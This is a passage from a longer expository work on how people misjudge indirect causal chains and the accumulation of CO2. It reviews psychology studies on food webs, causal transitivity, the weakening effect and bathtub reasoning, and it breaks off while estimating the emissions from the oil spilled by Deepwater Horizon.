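The effect depended on the structure of the web, not on the number of links between the disturbance and the species. White (2000) found in *Naive analysis of food web dynamics* that participants expected larger changes in a species at a dead end, with only one connection to the rest of the web, than in other species at the same distance from the disturbance. They expected smaller changes in species beyond a fork, where one route splits into two or more. These results are evidence against the simplest explanation of why people neglect indirect harm, that each extra step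 makes the harm seem a little smaller.

White suggested that people think of a disturbance as a change in energy that pushes on the rest of the system, while each part resists. A push that divides at a fork would then be weaker on each branch. Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann (2023) found something similar outside ecology. When a cause and its effects could vary by degrees, people tended to think that each link was weaker the more effects the cause had, but not when causes and effects could only be present or absent.

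White predicted that the dissipation effect would appear in judgements of any physical system that people can think of in terms of influence and resistance. The atmosphere seems to be such a system, and the intuition that effects dissipate is partly right for carbon dioxide. The gas spreads thinly around the planet, and land and ocean take up about half of it. But spreading the remainder does not reduce the heat it traps, because the warming depends on the total amount of gas in the air. Smoke from a bonfire, by contrast, becomes harmless as it drifts away because its danger depends on the concentration a person breathes.

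### Real food webs

Only about a tenth of the energy in plants typically ends up in the animals that eat them, and about a tenth of that in the predators. Changes in population need not shrink along the food chain in this way. In southwest Alaska in the 1990s, killer whales apparently began eating more sea otters. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, so the loss of otters let urchins strip the kelp forests, three links away from the killer whales.

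White's first paper describes the dissipation effect as not typical of real food webs. More recent ecologists agree that distant effects can be large. According to Abdala-Roberts, Puentes and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting the dots*, indirect effects can even be stronger than direct ones, because indirect links between species are far more numerous and several routes may reinforce each other. In one of their examples, farmers in Asia and Africa gave livestock diclofenac, a veterinary drug that made the carcasses poisonous to vultures. With fewer vultures competing for the carcasses, scavenging mammals met there more often and gave each other rabies, and more people then caught it. Abdala-Roberts and colleagues put the health costs at up to $1 billion a year in countries such as India.

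Atlantic cod are another example. Adult cod eat smaller fish and invertebrates that would otherwise eat cod eggs or compete with young cod. When fishing fleets removed the adults, these animals multiplied and kept the cod population low, even after governments banned fishing. The cod collapse in the early 1990s affected 39,000 fishers. A fisheries manager who assumed the disturbance would fade once fishing stopped would have expected the cod to recover.

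Abdala-Roberts and colleagues chose cases in which indirect effects had done serious damage, so the cases do not show how common such effects are. Computer models of food webs give a more general picture. In *Indirect Energy Flows in Niche Model Food Webs*, a measure of how much energy travels by indirect routes averaged 0.092 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.33, where 0 means none. It was higher in larger webs. Each indirect route carried little energy, but there were enough of them to matter together.

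Indirect effects can also cancel out. More food helps a predator, while more predators harm their prey, so effects that reach a species by different routes may push its numbers in opposite directions. *Causal links indicating ecosystem functioning in food webs* gives this mixture as a reason why ecologists find it so hard to predict how a food web will change. A person who guesses that a distant species will hardly change will therefore sometimes be right, but it is a mistake to expect this in every web. White warned that the dissipation effect might lead people to damage the environment unintentionally.

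### Wine, sleep and dreams

Participants in the food-web studies judged the size of an effect. Other psychologists have asked whether people accept that there is an effect at all. Causal transitivity is the inference that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Johnson and Ahn (2015), in *Causal networks or causal islands?*, tested it in five experiments with short stories about everyday events. Participants rated how far A caused B, how far B caused C, and how far A caused C. They rated the two separate links as strong in all these stories:

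| A | B | C | Did A cause C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl studied | He learned the material | He got a perfect score on the test | High ratings |
| Allison exercised for 20 minutes | She became thirsty | She drank a whole bottle of water | High ratings |
| Brad drank a glass of wine | He fell asleep | He had a dream | Low ratings |
| Ned ate very spicy food | He drank a lot of water | He had to urinate | Much lower ratings than for the two links |

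Johnson and Ahn think that people remember causes and effects in separate clusters, which they call causal islands. Studying, learning and passing a test belong to one familiar story. People also know that wine makes them sleepy and that sleep brings dreams, but they store these as two separate pieces of knowledge, even though both involve sleep. To decide whether wine caused a dream, they look for a single story that leads from one to the other, and they say no if they can't find one. If they kept all their causal knowledge in one connected network, they could link the wine to the dream through sleep.

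To test this, Johnson and Ahn ran a preliminary experiment to find out which chains people treated as a single unit. Those were the chains for which other participants accepted that A caused C. Johnson told the Yale Daily News that the way people talk follows the same pattern. Participants were happy to say that exercise causes people to drink water without mentioning thirst, but they did not find it natural to say that sex causes nausea without mentioning pregnancy, although they knew that sex can cause pregnancy and pregnancy can cause nausea.

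People are sometimes right to reject the overall link. Philosophers use the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the survival, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. A chain of weak links can also leave almost no connection between its ends. In *Causal Mechanisms*, a 2017 review of research on how people understand causes, the psychologists Johnson and Ahn explain why neither objection accounts for their results. The links were as strong in the rejected chains as in the accepted ones. They also confirmed that the first event affected the last one only through the middle event, as it should in a simple chain.

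The review describes an older experiment in which Lance Rips and Dedre Gentner asked people about a pan of water in a closed room. Participants very often said that one variable, such as air temperature, changed a second, and that the second changed a third, but that the first did not change the third. The physics of a closed room resembles the greenhouse effect more than wine and dreams do. But the participants also misunderstood some of the physics, so they may have been guessing about each pair separately.

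Many people probably keep petrol and heatwaves on different islands, grouping petrol with driving, prices and traffic, and heatwaves with weather and illness. Familiarity can join islands, however. "Fossil fuels cause climate change" is now so common a phrase that many people may remember it as a single fact, without the steps in between. Johnson and Ahn point out that little is known about how islands form, but they suspect that it depends on how close together events occur and how often people encounter them.

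People easily connect sex with birth and smoking with cancer, despite the long delays. In one experiment described in the review, Marc Buehner and Stuart McGregor had people watch a ball disappear down a hidden ramp and judge whether it caused a later event. When the ramp was shallow, so that the ball should have rolled slowly, participants judged the connection to be stronger if the event came after a longer delay. The decade between an emission and its peak warming could therefore obscure the link for people who expect pollution to do its damage at once, but not for people who know that the climate responds slowly.

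### When one of the links is a person

Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, argue that stored knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because people also reject some links in chains they have just learned. In their first experiment, 139 people in Britain saw a table of ten pupils in which, for example, the girls had high grades in gymnastics and the boys had low ones. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how appropriate it was to say that a pupil's gender was crucial for the grade.

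Half of the participants then learned that girls in the class were more agile and that agile pupils got higher grades. The other half learned that the teacher liked girls better and gave high grades to pupils he liked. When participants rated the same statement again, their ratings fell more if the middle step was the teacher's preference than if it was agility. Participants in the teacher group knew that gender determined whom he liked, but they now treated his preference as the real explanation.

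A second experiment tested whether this happens whenever a person makes a decision in the middle of a chain. It had 201 participants, who imagined a fairground swing where a red light told some passengers to get off, apparently because they were heavy. Participants then heard one of four explanations:

- **A scale.** A built-in scale turned on the light when the load was too great.
- **A careful operator.** The operator judged some passengers to be too heavy for safety.
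- **A biased operator.** The operator disliked heavy people and enjoyed embarrassing them.
- **A coincidence.** A central computer turned on the light when the electricity supply was irregular, so the passengers' weight had nothing to do with it.

With the careful operator, participants rated weight about as crucial as they did with the scale. With the biased operator, their ratings of weight fell as much as when weight was irrelevant. A human decision thus broke the chain only when the person behaved badly. Nagel and Stephan suggest that people care about how stable a connection is. Almost any other teacher would have graded the pupils fairly, so gender would not have mattered.

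The results are not very strong. The extra fall in ratings was modest, at 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.17 for the biased operator in the second, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. Tests of whether the overall pattern of ratings differed between explanations narrowly missed statistical significance in the first experiment and missed it by more in the second, so the conclusions depend on comparisons the researchers had planned beforehand. Participants who heard about the biased operator also remembered the link between weight and dislike as weaker than it was in the data, which may explain some of the fall.

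The link between the attacks and road deaths also passes through human decisions. An American who drove to avoid a hijacking broke no rule, so people who learned of the connection should accept that the attacks contributed to the death. If the driver was drunk, they would probably see drinking as the explanation, even if the attacks had led to the drinking. Every step between an exhaust pipe and a heatwave is chemistry or physics, with no human decision involved. But if an older person dies in a heatwave after a care home has ignored its own safety rules, people may explain the death by the neglect rather than by the heat or its causes, though they may not also shift the blame.

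### Knowing more and believing less

In the studies described so far, participants learned about a chain and judged whether its first event caused its last. Some psychologists have kept the evidence for an overall relationship the same and changed only whether participants heard about a middle step.

Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian Inference*, told students in Toulouse about sets of three variables, such as a person's magnesium level, sleep quality and muscle tone. All three were high in 40% of people and low in another 40%. In the remaining 20%, some were high and others low. The students then read a causal explanation of the pattern and estimated how likely a person with a high level of one variable was to have a high level of another.

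The causal explanation should not affect the answer. In a group of 300 people, 120 would have high levels of all three variables, 120 would have low levels of all three, and 60 would have a mixture. There are six possible mixtures, so if they are equally common, ten people have each. The 150 people with high magnesium are the 120 with high levels of all three and 30 with a mixture. Of these, 130 also sleep well, which is 87%. The same calculation gives 87% for any two of the three variables.

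Students nevertheless gave higher probabilities when one variable caused the other directly than when it did so through the third variable. They did this both in an experiment with 180 students who read the percentages and in one with 120 students who saw individual cases. The difference was fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations each time. Students also made little use of the data. Those who read no causal explanation in the first experiment gave an average of 52%, and in the last experiment, seeing 60 cases instead of five made no difference.

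Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, studied how people's view of a known causal relationship changes when they learn how it works. In each of seven experiments, participants had identical data about a cause and its effect, and heard that follow-up research had found either a direct link or a link through an intermediate step. They judged the effect less likely, given the cause, when they heard about an intermediate step. Stephan and colleagues named this the weakening effect and described it as a paradox, because knowing more about a mechanism makes people think the relationship is weaker.

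Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients recover after taking a drug, and researchers later discover that the drug works by raising the level of a hormone. The discovery doesn't change the recovery rate. If the drug raises the hormone in 90 patients, and only patients with the raised hormone recover, then 80 of those 90 recovered, or 89%. Multiplying the two links gives the 80% already measured (0.90 × 0.89). Someone who mistakenly thinks of the hormone as a new obstacle might instead reduce the 80% by a tenth, to 72%.

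Stephan and colleagues argue that the effect occurs because people confuse discovering a step that was always there with adding a step to a simpler process. Adding a step can weaken a relationship, as when a company introduces another approval before it sends out an order, but discovering a step in nature changes only what people know.

The weakening effect seems to contradict the common belief that people find a causal claim more convincing once they know how the cause produces the effect. Johnson and Ahn's review gives evidence for that belief. In one medical study, covering warts with duct tape removed 85% of them, compared with 60% for freezing, but many people would doubt the result without an explanation. The researchers suggested that the tape irritates the skin and sets off an immune response that destroys the virus. In an experiment by Ahn and three colleagues, participants were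 more willing to blame John for a traffic accident if they heard that he couldn't drive than if they heard that he was much more likely than other people to have accidents. Other participants had judged that the two statements implied equally strong statistical links.

The two results are compatible because the participants started with different beliefs. An explanation can persuade people who doubt any connection exists, but it may lead people who already accept the connection to judge it weaker. Agler and De Boeck describe a similar division between academic fields. In law and linguistics, a remote cause counts as less of a cause or as none, whereas in psychology, evidence of an intermediate process makes a causal claim more credible.

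Psychologists had found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route that leads to it, which they called the Unlikelihood Effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group who gave extremely low answers. Averages in the studies of causal chains may hide similar differences between people. Bes and colleagues grouped participants by their pattern of answers, and in their first experiment about a third were not clearly affected by the causal explanation.

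### How much to discount

People are right to lower their estimates for some chains. Suppose that an outcome depends on five links, each with a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The probability that all five hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 59%. The strength of the links matters as much as their number:

| Chance that each link holds | Two links | Five links | Ten links |
|---|---|---|---|
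| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

A chain of ten nearly certain links is more reliable than a chain of two doubtful ones. People who discount every long chain by the same amount will therefore be too sceptical about some and too trusting about others.

The calculation also assumes only one route. If two independent chains lead to the same outcome, each with a 59% chance of holding, the chance that both fail is 0.41 × 0.41, or 17%, so the outcome has an 83% chance of happening. With three chains, the chance is 93%. In this way, the many indirect routes in a food web can make up for the weakness of each. Burning fossil fuel can also harm the same person by several routes, including heat, floods and crop failures, although these routes are not independent because they all depend on warming.

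If each link passes on a share of an effect, the same multiplication applies to the effect's size. Five links that each pass on 90% leave 59% of the original. Links can also amplify an effect, and five that each made it 10% larger would make it 61% larger overall. Warming includes an amplifying link, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas.

The weakening effect does the most harm when scientists have already measured the relationship between the two ends of a chain, as they have for emissions and warming. Someone who took the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and discounted it for five steps with a 90% chance each would count the uncertainty twice and arrive at 0.27°C, the bottom of the likely range.

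Discounting the later links is easier to justify. Someone could almost fully accept that fuel causes warming and still reasonably doubt that petrol caused a particular drought.

### Sliders that move each other

In one kind of experiment, people make the opposite mistake and see too many direct connections. Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, showed 30 people three sliders that moved up and down on a screen. When one slider controlled another, the second drifted towards a position set by the first, with some random jitter. Participants could hold or drag any slider and watch the others. They had 45 seconds to work out each of 23 systems and had to say whether each of the six possible connections was regular, inverse or absent.

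On average they classified 82% of the connections correctly, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. But when X drove Y and Y drove Z, they usually reported that X also drove Z directly. Overall, they correctly classified only 16% of pairs linked solely through a third slider, which is worse than guessing. Of their errors, 82% were reports of connections that did not exist.

Davis and colleagues think that people look at one pair of sliders at a time. Someone who drags X and sees Z move a moment later concludes that X drives Z, without checking whether Y carried the movement. For 21 of the 30 participants, the computer model that best matched their answers considered each pair separately. Only four participants' answers were closer to those of a model that considered the whole system, although that model could have identified every system correctly from the same movements. Participants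 could control only one slider at a time, so they could not hold Y still while moving X, a test that would have made the answer obvious.

Participants may have known that X worked through Y and still counted this as driving Z. People say that the return of wolves to Yellowstone changed the plants there, though the wolves did this by affecting elk. Davis and colleagues doubt this explanation because the instructions included a video of a chain with no extra connection. Participants also reported indirect connections less often than direct ones, as the model of separate pairs predicts, since movements that pass through Y arrive later and with more jitter. Still, a person who uses "drive" loosely could have ignored the video. Some people who diagrammed the story about two agents likewise added a direct link to a chain they understood.

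### Watching a chain and hearing about one

The experiments differ in how participants learned about the chain. In the slider experiment, they moved X and saw Z respond before anyone told them about an intermediate step, so the overall relationship was the most obvious thing on the screen. Participants who read about wine and dreams learned the links one at a time and had to join them. In the experiments on the weakening effect, participants had data about the overall relationship, but a researcher then told them that it involved an intermediate step.

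The questions were different too. A participant can believe that X drives Z, as the sliders suggested, and still think that the relationship would be stronger if it were direct. Nagel and Stephan make a similar point about the stories. People who gave low ratings to Ned's spicy food may have accepted that it led to the trip to the toilet but thought that "cause" was the wrong word for it. On this reading, the ratings reflect how people use language, and someone who understood the chain could still give a low one.

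Whether people connect causal steps also depends on how familiar the events are. In an experiment by Irina Baetu and Andy Baker, people learned from data how A was related to B and how B was related to C, and then correctly inferred how A was related to C. The events were unfamiliar, so participants had no stories to draw on. Johnson and Ahn think that people in such cases use the statistics or a simple rule, and look for a story only when they recognise the events. Someone meeting the greenhouse effect for the first time might therefore connect its steps more easily than someone who already has firm but separate ideas about cars and weather.

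Most people are like the participants who read about a causal chain, because they can't change the world's emissions and watch the temperature respond. Explanations of climate change usually describe the intermediate steps, so the weakening effect could appear there.

It is also risky to apply the laboratory results directly to climate change, because the chains differ. The stories, the sliders and the chains of three variables had only two links, while the fossil-fuel chain has six. The number of links did not matter in White's studies, so the results from two links cannot simply be multiplied by three. Brad's wine was enough to send him to sleep, but no single journey is enough to cause a heatwave, so a driver who denies having caused one may understand the chain perfectly.

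Participants also had no reason to prefer one answer, because whether wine causes dreams is not a political question. The laboratory effects are small compared with the gap between American Democrats and Republicans over what causes global warming.

The Irish survey of mental models comes closest to a transitivity test for the climate. Probably about a fifth of participants accepted both links in the chain from economic growth through climate change to lower wellbeing, but only 6% said that growth decreases wellbeing. The gap resembles the pattern in Johnson and Ahn's stories. But growth also raises incomes and pays for hospitals, and participants had to give one answer for all its effects. Someone who connected growth to climate harm but thought its benefits were larger would have given the same answer as someone who never made the connection.

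## Carbon dioxide as water in a bathtub

Someone can accept every link between fossil fuels and warming and still misjudge how emissions affect the amount of CO2 in the air. Each year's emissions add to the CO2 already there, as a running tap adds water to a bathtub. The water that has accumulated in the tub is a stock, and the rates at which water enters through the tap and leaves through the drain are flows.

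For CO2, the yearly change in the amount in the air equals emissions minus removal by land and ocean. Removal here means the net amount, because plants and seawater also release CO2 but currently absorb more than they release. Suppose that emissions are 10 units a year and removal is 5:

| Emissions per year | Removal per year | Change in the stock per year | Change after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
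| 10 (no cut) | 5 | +5 | +50 |
| 7 (30% cut) | 5 | +2 | +20 |
| 5 (50% cut) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (70% cut) | 5 | −2 | −20 |

Even after a 30% cut in emissions, the stock rises by 2 units a year. It stops rising only when emissions have fallen by half.

The table holds removal at 5 for simplicity, but land and ocean absorb CO2 only because they have not yet caught up with the higher concentration in the air. If emissions halved and the concentration stopped rising, land and ocean would gradually catch up and absorb less each year. Emissions of 5 units would then raise the concentration again, so emissions would have to keep falling towards zero to hold it steady. If emissions stopped, land and ocean would continue to absorb some of the excess and the concentration would slowly fall.

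Warming also reduces how much carbon dioxide the land and ocean remove from the air. Over the past decade, they absorbed about 15% less than they would have without climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to new record in 2025* (2025). Weaker absorption accounts for about 8% of the rise in carbon dioxide concentration since 1960.

*Global Carbon Budget 2026*, the latest of the Global Carbon Project's yearly accounts, estimates that people emitted 42.8 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Land removed about 13 billion tonnes and the ocean about 12 billion, and the amount in the air grew by about 16 billion. The remaining 2 billion or so is a discrepancy between estimates made by different methods.

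Land absorbed more CO2 in 2025 than in any previous year on record, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, had weakened this uptake in 2023 and 2024. The amount of CO2 in the air therefore grew little more than half as fast in 2025 as in 2024, even though fossil emissions rose by 1.2%.

In a typical year, land and ocean remove about half of CO2 emissions, so the example of 10 units in and 5 out is close to reality. If emissions fell 30% from today's level and land and ocean kept removing the same amount as now, CO2 in the air would still rise by about 9 billion tonnes in the first year.

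### What the MIT students thought

Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested whether highly educated people understand this rule. They gave 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a short description of the climate system, based on an IPCC summary, and one of two scenarios for the century. In one, the concentration of CO2 rose to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. In the other, it fell to 340 parts per million and levelled off. The students had to say what path of emissions would produce their scenario. (The real concentration has already passed 400.)

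In the rising scenario, emissions must fall until they equal removal by the time the concentration levels off. In the falling scenario, they must drop below removal for a while before the two become equal. Students sketched curves in two of the three answer formats and chose from seven written descriptions in the third. The format made little difference, according to Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018) in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*.

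84% of the students gave answers that broke the accumulation rule. Most thought the carbon dioxide concentration could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting a bathtub never to overflow when water enters faster than it drains.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney explained this as pattern matching, the assumption that a stock follows the same path as its inflow. Someone who sees the concentration rise and level off draws emissions that do the same. The shortcut works for things that do not accumulate, such as road noise, which rises and falls with the traffic.

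Other people try to apply the rule but get it wrong. Xie and colleagues showed 141 staff and students at the University of Western Australia four graphs and asked which would make the concentration level off. At first, 44% chose correctly, compared with 6% to 44% in earlier studies. When participants explained their choices, 21% matched patterns and 28% misapplied the rule. Some thought the concentration would stay the same if the gap between emissions and removal stayed the same, but a constant gap makes it rise at a constant rate.

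### Why waiting looks safe

Sterman and Booth Sweeney wanted to explain a contradiction in American opinion. Most Americans believed that climate change posed serious risks, but also that large cuts in emissions could wait until there was more evidence of harm. If the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose and fell with emissions, waiting would be reasonable, because a government could cut emissions once the harm was clear and the concentration would soon fall.

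If emissions are 10 units a year and removal is 5, waiting ten years adds 50 units to the stock. If everyone then halved their emissions overnight, emissions would equal removal and the 50 extra units would stay. Even if emissions stopped, draining the excess at 5 units a year would take ten years, and longer in reality because land and ocean would absorb less as the concentration fell. The latest emissions would not yet have had their full effect on temperature, because the warming from a typical emission peaks about a decade later.

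Delay can therefore make people complacent, both by hiding the harm at first and by leading them to think they can undo it as quickly as they can change their behaviour. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, cite a survey in which people estimated that CO2 leaves the air within decades of being emitted, although some of it stays for thousands of years.

Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggested that such mistakes might explain weak support for climate policy better than uncertainty about the harm or giving little weight to future harm. Their experiment showed that these mistakes were common, but not that they caused people to prefer waiting.

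### Are the graphs to blame?

Most of these experiments required people to read or draw graphs, so the mistakes might come from trouble with graphs rather than with accumulation. *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats* (Fischer, Degen and Funke, 2015) tested whether people do better without graphs. An earlier conference paper, *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, reported an experiment with 277 people aged 18 to 75. About 80% of them solved stock-and-flow problems that used only words, whether or not the topic was familiar.

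Sterner and colleagues offer a different explanation in a 2019 study. Their 214 participants came from 49 countries and were taking a free online course on sustainability. Most had a university degree, but only 21% chose the right graph in a version of the MIT task. The researchers then asked some participants directly how emissions and removal must be related for the amount of CO2 to stop rising, and 54% answered correctly. Among others who were asked the same question about water in a bathtub, 70% answered correctly.

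Sterner and colleagues concluded that most people know the rule but do not realise that it applies to the graph task. They suggested that this could also explain Fischer's results, because a verbal problem may prompt people to use the rule. But their direct questions had written answers instead of graphs, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

Difficulty with graphs probably doesn't explain all of the errors. The MIT students did no better when they answered in writing, although their scenario was still presented as a graph. In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez varied how familiar the problem was, how motivated people were to solve it and how the graph presented it, and still concluded that the misunderstanding was widespread.

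The participants' explanations in the online course suggest another difficulty. About 17% wrote about deforestation, population growth or what governments would probably do, although the task was only to work out which flows would produce a given concentration. Their knowledge of climate change seems to have kept them from treating the task as a question about two quantities.

This matters outside the laboratory because journalists rarely explain which rule to apply. In 2017, a *New York Times* journalist asked how the amount of CO2 in the air could be rising faster than ever if emissions had stopped rising. Emissions were still far above removal, and removal varies from year to year. The journalist may have asked only on the readers' behalf, but anyone thinking of a bathtub would not have found the question puzzling.

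### Students who can do the mathematics

For *'Out into space?'*, Sterner, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten third-year students of engineering mathematics at a Swedish university for about 70 minutes each. They chose students with a range of scores on an earlier test, so the ten do not represent engineers in general. The programme is one of the hardest in Sweden to get into, and the students had studied calculus for years.

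Most of those interviewed could apply the accumulation rule. Only two relied on pattern matching when asked to draw emissions and removal for a concentration that levels off, though two others had switched from faulty to correct reasoning shortly before or during the interview. Most could also write an equation for the yearly change, but fewer could turn it into an expression for the total amount at a given time, a routine step in their mathematics courses.

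The students knew much less about where the CO2 goes. When they drew a diagram of what affects the amount in the air, all ten included emissions, seven included removal and three included the ocean. One student thought that emissions escaped into space and that the ozone layer held some of them back. This student was astonished that people emit billions of tonnes of CO2, because a gas did not seem like something that could weigh a tonne.

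None of the students showed that they understood how removal depends on past emissions. Two said the path of emissions and removal didn't matter as long as they were equal. This is correct as arithmetic, and the table above uses the same simplification, but in the real climate emissions and removal can stay equal only if both decline. A student who missed this might think that halving emissions once would be enough.

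### Analogies, practice and discussion

The bathtub analogy has a modest effect as a teaching aid. Guy, Kashima and colleagues tested it on students and the Australian public in *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub*. Students who thought through the analogy did better when they read about emissions in text, but not when they saw the information in a graph. Among the public, the analogy helped in both formats, possibly more for people who had finished high school.

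In the online course, 63 people read an explanation that compared the atmosphere to a bathtub. Their success rate on the graph task rose from 22% to 30%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 77 who had to answer the bathtub question themselves, the rate rose from 17% to 29%, which was weak evidence of an improvement. So most people who had just correctly explained how to keep the water level in a bathtub constant did not apply the same reasoning to CO2 a few minutes later.

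Practice with a simulation seems to help more. In experiments reported by Sewell, Rayner and colleagues (2017) in *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation*, people who set emissions and watched the concentration respond round by round later did better than people without that practice. In one of these experiments, participants lost money when the concentration left a target range, and they learned to control it better when they got feedback more often and the simulated climate responded faster. The real climate responds slowly, and nobody can restart it after a mistake.

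To test the effect of discussion, Xie and colleagues first asked 141 participants to choose a graph. Some then spent ten minutes reconsidering their choice alone, while others discussed it in an online chat in pairs or groups of four and agreed on an answer.

| | Correct at first | Correct after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alone (21 people) | 38% | 38% |
| Pairs (20 pairs) | 53% of individuals | 65% of pairs |
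| Groups of four (20 groups) | 41% of individuals | 75% of groups |

Only the groups of four improved by more than chance could plausibly explain. Of those who worked alone, 80% typed nothing during the ten minutes, although the instructions asked them to question their assumptions.

The jump from 41% to 75% overstates how much people learned, because one member who knows the answer can persuade the other three. Fifteen of the 20 groups started with at least one member who had chosen the right graph, and 15 ended with the right answer, including two that had started with nobody correct. A better measure is what members said after the discussion they would have chosen themselves, and 61% of those answers were correct, a gain of 20 percentage points. That is still larger than the gains from the bathtub explanation, but this test used multiple choice, and Xie and colleagues did not check whether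 the improvement lasted.

### Running an economy

In ordinary life, people emit CO2 as a side effect of trying to earn a living, without aiming to stabilise it. Sewell and colleagues built this into a game in which each player tried to at least double the size of an economy by setting a yearly growth target between −5% and +5% for 250 rounds. Growth produced CO2 emissions, which accumulated and warmed the planet after a delay, and warming made further growth harder. High targets worked at first, but eventually the planet was so warm that no target could make the economy grow.

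After each round, all players saw the size of the economy, the concentration of CO2 and the temperature. Half of them, the informed players, also read a paragraph explaining how the three were connected and warning that the effects would be delayed and hard to reverse. The first experiment had 100 psychology students in Melbourne, and the second had 112 Americans recruited online.

The uninformed players set higher targets than the informed players, and their economies grew quickly and then shrank. The informed players' economies grew steadily and came closer to the goal, with less CO2 and less warming. Sewell and colleagues calculated that the best strategy was a target of about 2.25% for most of the game, followed by higher targets near the end, when the resulting warming would come too late to matter. The informed players came close to this strategy.

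Political views about climate change are unlikely to explain the difference, because the explanation also helped players who managed a population of bacteria under the same equations, with the quantities renamed. In the climate version, having read the explanation accounted for 14% of the variation in how well the Australian students met the goal, but only 9% among the Americans.

The paragraph also advised players to keep CO2 from rising too high, so they may just have followed the advice. Sewell and colleagues think this unlikely because the informed players adjusted their targets as conditions changed, but they suggest testing a group that gets the advice without the explanation. The game also made one person responsible for the whole economy and all of the damage, whereas a driver who understands the same connections gets the full benefit of a journey and suffers almost none of the harm.

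Hearing about the intermediate steps made these players more careful, whereas in the experiments on the weakening effect it made a cause seem weaker. The results probably differ because the players, unlike those participants, had no other reason to suspect a connection.

### Accumulation and climate policy

There is weak evidence that people who understand accumulation are keener on early action, as they should be if misunderstanding it makes people complacent. Xie and colleagues asked participants whether society should wait and see, go slowly or act now. Those who chose the right graph were not reliably more likely to say "act now". Support for acting now rose from 69% to 81% over the session, but it rose whether people had worked alone or in groups, so group discussion cannot explain the increase. In Guy and colleagues' experiment, however, students who worked through the bathtub analogy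 were more likely to prefer strong action.

Nobody in Xie and colleagues' sample favoured waiting at the start, so the study could not test whether better understanding would change the minds of people who favour waiting. The online course had the same problem. Of the 167 participants who answered a question about policy, 93% wanted strong action immediately, although only about a fifth of the full sample had solved the graph task. People evidently do not need to understand accumulation to support climate policy. Many may do so because they trust scientists or because people they know support it, and in the United States party identity has a large influence.

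Understanding may matter more for how large a cut people think is enough, which none of these studies' policy questions covered. Someone who wants strong action but assumes that the concentration rises and falls with emissions could be satisfied with a policy that stops emissions from growing. If emissions stayed at their 2025 level and land and ocean kept removing about half of them, the concentration would still rise by nearly 3 parts per million every year.

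## One oil spill and the same oil burned

Crude oil allows a cleaner comparison than a car crash and a litre of petrol, because the same barrel can do harm in an accident or in ordinary use. A leak at sea does sudden damage that cameras can film, while burning the oil as fuel adds to the carbon dioxide already in the air. A court has estimated how many barrels leaked in one famous accident, so it is possible to calculate roughly what harm the same oil would have done as fuel.

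### The accident

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well, which the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, about 50 miles from Louisiana. The explosions and fire killed 11 workers. Oil then flowed for nearly three months and affected beaches, wetlands and wildlife in five states, as Elliott reported for National Public Radio. The spill itself caused none of these deaths and mainly harmed wildlife, fishing and tourism.

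No meter measured the oil, so its volume had to be estimated. Experts for the US government put the amount that left the reservoir at about 5.0 million barrels, and BP put it at 3.26 million. Judge Carl Barbier settled on 4.0 million in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). Engineers had captured 0.81 million barrels before the oil reached the sea, so 3.19 million entered the Gulf. The judge had already ruled that BP was grossly negligent, and had assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to Halliburton, a contractor on the well.

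The number of barrels mattered because American law sets fines for oil spills by the barrel. The maximum was $4,300 a barrel, for a total of $13.7 billion, according to GOMURC's *3.19 Million Barrels Spilled, BP Faces $13.7 Billion in Fines* (2015). By then BP had spent more than $42 billion on the disaster, Offshore Technology reported. Later in 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government, five states and local authorities $20.8 billion, including a fine of $5.5 billion. If nothing had gone wrong, BP would have sold the 3.19 million barrels for about $250 million, and no regulator would have fined anyone for the emissions when customers burned them.

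The spill reduced American support for offshore drilling, but not for long. Pew Research Center found that 63% of Americans favoured more offshore drilling in February 2010, 44% in June, while the oil was still flowing, and 65% in March 2012. Rising petrol prices probably helped support recover, so the polls do not show how quickly the memory of the spill faded.

There is little sign that people connected the accident with the climate. In Gallup's yearly poll, 52% of Americans worried at least a fair amount about global warming in March 2010, and 51% did in March 2011. Lawrence Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 2,023 people on the Gulf coasts of Louisiana and Florida in late summer 2010. About a quarter said the spill had changed their views on other environmental issues, such as global warming or protecting wildlife, but people are poor judges of what has changed their minds.

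### How many deaths if the oil had been burned?

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that burning a barrel of crude oil produces 0.43 tonnes of CO2. A barrel contains about 5.8 million British thermal units of energy, with 20.3 kilograms of carbon per million units. That makes 118 kilograms of carbon, and each kilogram becomes 3.67 kilograms of CO2 when it combines with oxygen. Burning the 3.19 million barrels would therefore have produced about 1.37 million tonnes of CO2.

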